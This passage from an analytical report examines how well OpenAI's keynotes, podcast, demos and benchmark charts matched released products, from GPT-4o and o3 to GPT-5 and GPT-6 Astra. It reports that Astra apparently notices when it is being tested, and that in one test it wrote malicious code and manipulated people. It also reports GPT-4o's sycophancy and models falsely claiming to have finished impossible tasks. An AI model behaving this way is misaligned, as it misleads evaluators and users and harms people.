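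OpenAI's CEO did not mention the model on stage. Associated Press' *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns* (2026) reported that he avoided mentioning security concerns about OpenAI's most advanced models. He closed by saying he hoped AI would bring something more like a Renaissance than an industrial revolution, and that people "cannot and should not automate" some parts of life.

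He did call GPT-6 Astra the best-aligned model OpenAI had made, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the keynote. The account also mentions safeguards built into Dots, the always-on agents he was launching, which run on Astra. Users can decide which apps a Dot may use and how it may use a computer. When a Dot looks for useful work on its own, it can read from connected apps but cannot send messages or change anything.

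Critics had already disputed the claim about Astra's alignment. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, objected that Astra is remarkably good at noticing when it is being tested, which might partly explain its good results. It also cited a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in a setting similar to those behind the summer's incidents, where Astra wrote malicious code and tried to manipulate people in order to solve a task. Astra could be OpenAI's best-aligned model and still behave dangerously in such a test. Pachocki's essay makes a narrower claim, that Astra is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

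Someone who watched only the keynote would have heard that the new agents were safe to trust with a job, but nothing about the stronger model that had just failed OpenAI's own tests. A product keynote has good reasons to focus on products, and OpenAI shared safety information elsewhere that day. Altman had answered questions about the shelved model on television, and OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on Dots to Astra's system card.

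Altman had been much blunter with an outside interviewer earlier that month. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he said "we are just sailing in unknown waters" and predicted that progress on alignment and safety would determine how fast OpenAI moved from then on.

### The OpenAI Podcast

The OpenAI Podcast gives the company's staff much more time to explain themselves. It began on 18 June 2025 with an interview with Altman. Its host, Andrew Mayne, is a writer who used to work at OpenAI, most recently as its science communicator. OpenAI describes the podcast as a view of AI from "the people closest to the work".

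The OpenAI Podcast had 20 episodes by 4 June 2026, totalling about 15 hours. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast OpenAI Podcast* lists the guests and timed chapters. OpenAI staff appear in 19 episodes and are the only guests in 16. The one episode without them was recorded at DevDay 2025 with four start-ups. The other outside guests were two students, two executives from the chip company Broadcom, which was announcing a partnership with OpenAI, and Vinod Khosla, whose firm has invested in OpenAI.

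None of these nine outsiders came from a regulator, a rival lab or a safety institute. One of them, Zachary Lipton, had criticized OpenAI, complaining about "weapons-grade press releases" at the time of the Rubik's Cube films. He appeared in the DevDay episode on behalf of Abridge, a medical start-up.

Five episodes have chapters that are clearly about safety.

| Episode | Date | Safety in the chapter list | Length (min:sec) |
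|---|---|---|---|
| 2, on ChatGPT | 1 July 2025 | The sycophancy incident; cultural shifts in safety | 7:55 |
| 5, on AGI | 15 August 2025 | AI safety and alignment, with medicine | 2:40 |
| 13, on advertising | 9 February 2026 | Guardrails for sensitive conversations | 1:40 |
| 15, on the Model Spec | 25 March 2026 | The whole episode | 37:26 |
| 16, on life sciences | 16 April 2026 | Biological risk, access and safeguards | 5:55 |

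The chapters in the table add up to about 56 minutes, or 6% of the total, and a single episode accounts for two thirds of that. Chapter titles are a rough guide, because guests can talk about safety under any heading. Episode 6, for instance, has an eight-minute chapter called "Security and the 2030 outlook", which the table leaves out. Still, some of the gaps are surprising. Episode 9 spends 74 minutes on Atlas, a browser with an agent that can act on websites for its user. Malicious instructions hidden in a web page can mislead such an agent, but none of the episode's chapter titles mentions security.

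The podcast's longer format allows more discussion of a product's faults than is likely in a launch livestream, and episode 2 is the best example. Its guests were Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Two months earlier, an update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with bad ideas, and OpenAI had withdrawn it within days. A chapter of almost four minutes covers this failure and reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that uses people's ratings. This method can contribute to such behaviour because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to please them.

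The conversation about the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, featured Jason Wolfe, a researcher who works on it. About two of its 37 minutes covered the "chain of command", the order of priority when instructions conflict. OpenAI's rules come first, then the app developer's, then the user's.

Mayne and Wolfe also spent four minutes on edge cases such as Santa Claus, which is awkward for a model that is supposed to be honest and may be talking to a child. In other chapters, they compared the document with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and with the constitution that Anthropic, a rival lab, wrote for its models.

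For users, how closely the models follow the spec matters at least as much. Three chapters, together less than five minutes long, covered how the spec translates into behaviour, what happens when a model disagrees with it, and how smaller models follow it. Another minute covered whether the chain of thought is useful for alignment, the method whose decline Pachocki described in September.

In episode 16, Joy Jiao and Yunyun Wang of OpenAI spent six minutes on biological risk alone, twice the length of the o3 stream's closing safety segment. A model that helps scientists develop drugs could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen, so OpenAI has to decide who gets access to it and with what safeguards.

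The podcast's weakness is that a former employee is interviewing current staff on their employer's show. Mayne raises awkward subjects, as in the chapter on sycophancy, but neither he nor his guests have much reason to pursue them. In the October 2025 stream, for example, Altman repeated that OpenAI had no plans for an advertising-based business model, according to The Decoder. By February 2026 the company was testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and Asad Awan, who helps lead that work, came on the podcast to explain why. The chapter on scepticism about advertisements took three of the episode's 25 minutes.

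The hosts of TBPN, the talk show OpenAI agreed to buy in April 2026, may be tougher interviewers if the show keeps its editorial independence.

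## Did the demos and charts match what users got?

Critics have made three complaints about OpenAI's demos and charts. OpenAI showed some features months before the public could use them, announced some results that depended on conditions ordinary users did not have, and broadcast two charts in August 2025 that were wrong. How serious each complaint is depends largely on what OpenAI told viewers at the time.

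### Features shown long before release

| Feature | Shown | Available | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 image input | March 2023 | September 2023 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o voice | 13 May 2024 | July 2024 for a test group, September 2024 for most paying users | 4 months |
| GPT-4o video and screen sharing | 13 May 2024 | 12 December 2024 | 7 months |
| GPT-4o image output | 13 May 2024 | March 2025 | 10 months |
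| Sora | February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 10 months |

In the GPT-4 livestream, Greg Brockman photographed a handwritten sketch of a website, and the model turned it into a working page. OpenAI made clear in its written announcement that image input was a research preview that the public could not use yet.

GPT-4o caused more confusion, because OpenAI released something with that name on the day of the demo. On stage, the voice assistant coached Mark Chen through a breathing exercise, told a bedtime story in an increasingly dramatic voice and interpreted between English and Italian for Mira Murati. It also helped another researcher, Barret Zoph, solve a simple equation on paper. But it started on the equation before Zoph had shown it, and when he asked it to read the mood on his face, it first described a wooden surface.

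The version of GPT-4o that users received that day could read text and images but write only text. Willison (2024) explained in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* why so many of them thought they had the new voice. The ChatGPT app already had a voice mode, in which one model turned the user's speech into text, the language model wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. This older mode still worked with GPT-4o selected, so people who tapped the headphone icon got something Willison considered impressive but "nothing like as good" as the demo. Users could make the same mistake with images, because the app could still make them with DALL-E 3, an older model.

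OpenAI had stated the limits in its announcement, where it promised the other features "over the upcoming weeks and months", so anyone who read it was properly informed. But the app misled people for three days, until OpenAI added a notice to the iPhone version on 16 May saying that a new voice mode was on its way.

The schedule was less reliable. OpenAI had planned to give the new voice mode to a small group of paying users in late June. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT’s upgraded Voice Mode is being delayed* reproduces the statement in which OpenAI postponed this by a month and said all Plus subscribers should have it in the autumn. OpenAI said it was making the model safer by improving its ability to "detect and refuse certain content". It was also improving the user experience and preparing its computers for millions of people talking at once. It did not say in the statement which of these caused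 the delay. OpenAI gave no date for video and screen sharing, which arrived on the sixth of the 12 Days of OpenAI.

Someone who paid for a subscription in May 2024 because "the coming weeks" sounded soon had reason to feel misled, although OpenAI did say that these features were still to come, and technology companies often demonstrate features before releasing them.

By September 2026 the waits were much shorter, though customers still complained. In the launch post for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI told most paying users to expect a wait of a few days. 鲍 reported in *GPT-6 Astra上线首日翻车* that the first customers to get the model were users of Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity platform. Subscribers to the expensive Pro plan, who were used to getting new models first, objected loudly.

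Altman apologised for the messy launch of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI offered paying users a reset of their usage limits for each day they went without it, according to 凤凰网's *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱* (2026). By the morning of 5 September in China, Altman had announced access for all the main paid plans in ChatGPT Work and Codex. Users waited about a day, and OpenAI had warned of the delay.

### The Sky voice

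OpenAI withdrew Sky, the voice in the GPT-4o demo, before most people could try the new voice mode. Many listeners thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who voices an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. Altman had called *Her* his favourite science fiction film, and during the launch he posted the single word "her" on X. Fortune (2024) suggested that the post may have made the dispute worse.

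Johansson said publicly that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT and that she had declined. He had told her that her voice would be comforting to people. She wrote that the voice in the demo was "eerily similar" to her own.

OpenAI replied with a timeline, *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024). It traces Sky to a call for voice actors on 10 May 2023, which brought in more than 400 submissions. The chosen actors recorded in June and July. Altman first spoke to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice on 11 September, and she declined a week later. Sky launched in ChatGPT with four other voices on 25 September. On 10 May 2024, three days before the GPT-4o launch, Altman contacted Johansson's team again to ask if she would reconsider.

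OpenAI paused Sky on 19 May. The next day Altman said the voice belonged to another actress and "was never intended to resemble hers", and apologised for not communicating better.

If these dates are right, OpenAI recorded Sky before it asked Johansson, so it did not hire a soundalike in response to her refusal. The dates don't show whether OpenAI chose Sky partly because it resembled the voice in the film. Altman's post and his second approach to Johansson so close to the launch made it reasonable to suspect that.

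### The o3 that viewers saw and the o3 they got

In the December 2024 preview of o3, Mark Chen said the model could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath with "aggressive test-time compute settings". FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems made by the research group Epoch AI. Other models at the time scored under 2%.

OpenAI released o3 the following April, and it scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that result alongside scores of 15% to 19% for the smaller o4-mini. In 2025, the gap between 25% and 10% looked like a broken promise. Newer models have since saturated even the benchmark's hardest tier, where GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

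Both figures can be correct, because a model's score depends partly on test-time compute, the computing power it uses while it answers. With more of it, a model can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep its most frequent answer. Epoch AI said in comments carried by BusinessGhana that OpenAI might have used more test-time compute, a more powerful scaffold (the software that runs the model during a test), or a different set of problems. An early version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, while Epoch AI's April test used 290. OpenAI's published December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's.

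The model had changed too. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for cost, speed and everyday usefulness, according to Candid.Technology.

The clearest evidence comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit whose president, Greg Kamradt, appeared in the December stream. Its benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, is a set of visual puzzles in which a model must work out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) compares the two versions of o3.

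| Version of o3 | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | Low compute | 76% |
| Preview, December 2024 | High compute | 88% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53% |

At its high setting, the released model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before failing or running out of time, so ARC Prize did not count that score. OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the public o3 was a different model from the December preview and that customers could not buy as much computing as the preview had used. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not directly trained the released version on it.

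OpenAI did tell viewers about some of these conditions. Chen mentioned the compute settings, the stream's title was "Early evals for OpenAI o3", and the ARC chart plotted scores against the compute used per task. However, Altman said at the end that the full o3 would come out shortly after o3-mini, so viewers would naturally have expected to get the model in the charts. OpenAI may not have settled the details of the release version by then, but it could have warned viewers that the product might score lower.

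### Who paid for FrontierMath

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark, FrontierMath. Epoch AI didn't mention this when it first published FrontierMath in November 2024, and the funding came to light only with the o3 announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In January, Fortune (2025) wrote of "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

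Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 problems, which Epoch AI would withhold. That set was still unfinished when Epoch AI published the explanation. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed permission from OpenAI to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the benchmark's November launch but received permission only shortly before the o3 stream. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying for them.

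A developer that holds the answers to a test could train on them, deliberately or by accident. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to, and no evidence has emerged that it trained on the answers. The differences in model, computing and problems are enough to explain the gap between 25% and 10%. Even without training on the answers, a company can use such a test to choose which version of a model to present.

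Viewers had fair warning about the compute settings but were not told that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI announced the partnership around the time of the stream but disclosed these facts only a month later. Both organisations were responsible, since OpenAI controlled permission to disclose them and Epoch AI accepted the contract. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open.

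### The editing behind "air head"

OpenAI introduced Sora with short clips in February 2024, then gave a few artists early access. The best-known result was "air head", a roughly 90-second film about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. A team of three at the Toronto company Shy Kids spent up to two weeks making it.

Patrick Cederberg, who did the post-production, described the work in fxguide's *Actually using SORA*. Sora generated all the footage, but it could not keep a character the same from one shot to the next. The balloon came out in other colours, with a face on it, or with a string hanging down the man's shirt. The team isolated the balloon to recolour it and removed the unwanted details by hand. Sora also failed to produce a tilt up from the man's jeans to his head, because it always kept the balloon in the picture. Shy Kids generated that shot in a tall format and faked the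 camera movement by cropping.

Many clips came out in slow motion, so the team had to speed them up. The team generated everything at low resolution, enlarged it with other software, and added film grain. The voice was Cederberg's and the music was the company's own. The film mostly used each clip as a single take and didn't combine several clips into one image.

Cederberg guessed that they had generated about 300 times as much footage as they used, but added that his maths was bad. He also spoke of "hundreds" of clips of 10 to 20 seconds each. At 300 to 1, a 90-second film would need at least 1,350 20-second clips, so the true ratio was probably lower, though the film still took far more than a single prompt.

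Futurism complained that OpenAI had presented "air head" without any disclaimer about the extra editing, and heise online's *Sora's "Air Head"* made the same point. But OpenAI's *Sora* (2024), the page that introduced the film, says that the artists edited the videos and "had the freedom to modify the content Sora generated". That sentence was on the page by 27 April 2024, a month after publication. OpenAI may have added it after the complaints, in which case they were right. If it was there from the start, OpenAI did disclose the editing, but too vaguely to show how much work it involved.

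### The charts in the GPT-5 stream

The chart errors in the GPT-5 livestream of August 2025 were different, because no extra information about the tests could have made the charts correct. FlowingData, a data graphics website, noted that they appear at 5:00 and 30:30 in the recording.

The chart at 5:00 compared scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, shared the faulty chart after OpenAI had already corrected it. Its labels gave these scores:

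- **GPT-5:** 74.9% when it reasoned before answering, 52.8% when it did not
- **o3:** 69.1%
- **GPT-4o:** 30.8%

The chart in the broadcast made GPT-5 seem far ahead of o3 with or without reasoning, but GPT-5 led by 5.8 percentage points with reasoning and trailed by 16.3 without it. The bar for GPT-5 without reasoning (52.8%) was taller than o3's (69.1%), which was the same height as the bar for 30.8%.

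The deception chart at 30:30 included a test that gave models impossible coding tasks, which a model may falsely claim to have completed. GPT-5 was labeled 50.0% and o3 47.4%, yet GPT-5's bar was much shorter. OpenAI later corrected the GPT-5 label to 16.5%, as PC Gamer reports in *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*. The bar itself was correct, since PC Gamer had estimated that o3's was about three times as tall, which fits 47.4% against 16.5%.

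The error in the coding chart made GPT-5 look better than it was, while the misprinted deception rate made it look slightly worse than its predecessor, even though OpenAI had measured a large improvement. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* stated that the charts made GPT-5 seem better at avoiding deception than it was, but the corrected figure contradicts this.

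Altman's explanation matches this evidence. He wrote on Reddit that the numbers on the coding chart were accurate but the bars were not, and that "on another slide we screwed up numbers". He blamed tired people working late and said a lot comes together in the last hours before a livestream. Several writers had joked that GPT-5 must have drawn the charts, which he denied.

OpenAI corrected its written post the same day, but the recording on YouTube still shows the wrong charts, as Landymore pointed out in *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) also gives deception rates for conversations typical of real ChatGPT use, 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning. These numbers are more relevant to ordinary users than results from a test built from impossible tasks.

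The mistakes were probably accidental, because a company trying to deceive its audience would be unlikely to overstate its own model's deception rate or print the true numbers above misleading bars. But the presenters carried on with a visibly wrong chart on screen.

The correction also drew attention to OpenAI's use of 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which it said were the ones it had validated on its own systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 74.5%, so some people suspected OpenAI of leaving out difficult tasks to finish 0.4 points ahead. GPT-5 would have scored about 71.5% if it had failed all 23 missing tasks and about 76.1% if it had solved them all, so it is impossible to tell from the published figures which model was better.

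### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

The correct version of the coding chart helps explain why many users disliked GPT-5. It showed a score of 74.9% with reasoning and 52.8% without. ChatGPT had a fast model for most questions, a slower one that reasoned, and a router that chose between them. A programmer whose question went to the fast model got performance closer to the lower score. The day after the launch, Altman wrote that the router had not worked for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

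OpenAI disclosed some of the limits in the small print of its post, though they mattered a great deal to people who opened ChatGPT after the stream. It had run its tests at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. Free users might have to wait a few days for full reasoning, and anyone who reached a usage limit would get a smaller model.

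The launch was also poorly received because OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o and several other models at once, and many users were attached to GPT-4o. OpenAI soon brought it back for paying customers. *Skip The Hype Reel*, by an analyst at the research firm Forrester, called the stream "underwhelming" and the physics demo "painful to watch", but found "a significantly improved core system" in the system card. Altman later said that OpenAI had thoroughly botched parts of the launch.

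### GPT-6 Astra's changing scores

The arguments about test conditions resumed in September 2026, this time over a written post in which OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize test built from unfamiliar games. ARC Prize confirmed the result, but the model scored 62.7% when ARC Prize ran it with its own standard software.

The difference came from the harness, the software that determines which tools a model has and what it can remember between steps. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same basic interface and lets it choose which notes to keep. OpenAI's version preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, even with its reasoning effort set to none.

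OpenAI has a good argument for testing this way. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) showed that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol could solve all six levels of a game with the same two features switched on. Outside developers can use those features too, so customers could get the performance behind Astra's higher score, which was not true of o3's December score.

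However, the comparison with older models was misleading. Many reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. The opening of OpenAI's launch post gives the 99.9% without mentioning the harness.

Other scores changed after OpenAI published them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post from the first two days. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the score OpenAI listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Two Anthropic models gained on a health benchmark, so not every change helped OpenAI.

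OpenAI told Forlini that most tests have "noise within a few percentage points" and that it had made corrections so users could compare models properly. That could explain the change in the hallucination rate, although those 2.2 points halved it. It explains less well why a rival's score moved by almost ten points in three hours. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get a better score. They also found that the system card omitted the number of questions in the hallucination test.

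Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores moved so close to a launch, because the model and the test settings are often still changing. He wanted companies to report what they changed whenever they revised a published score.
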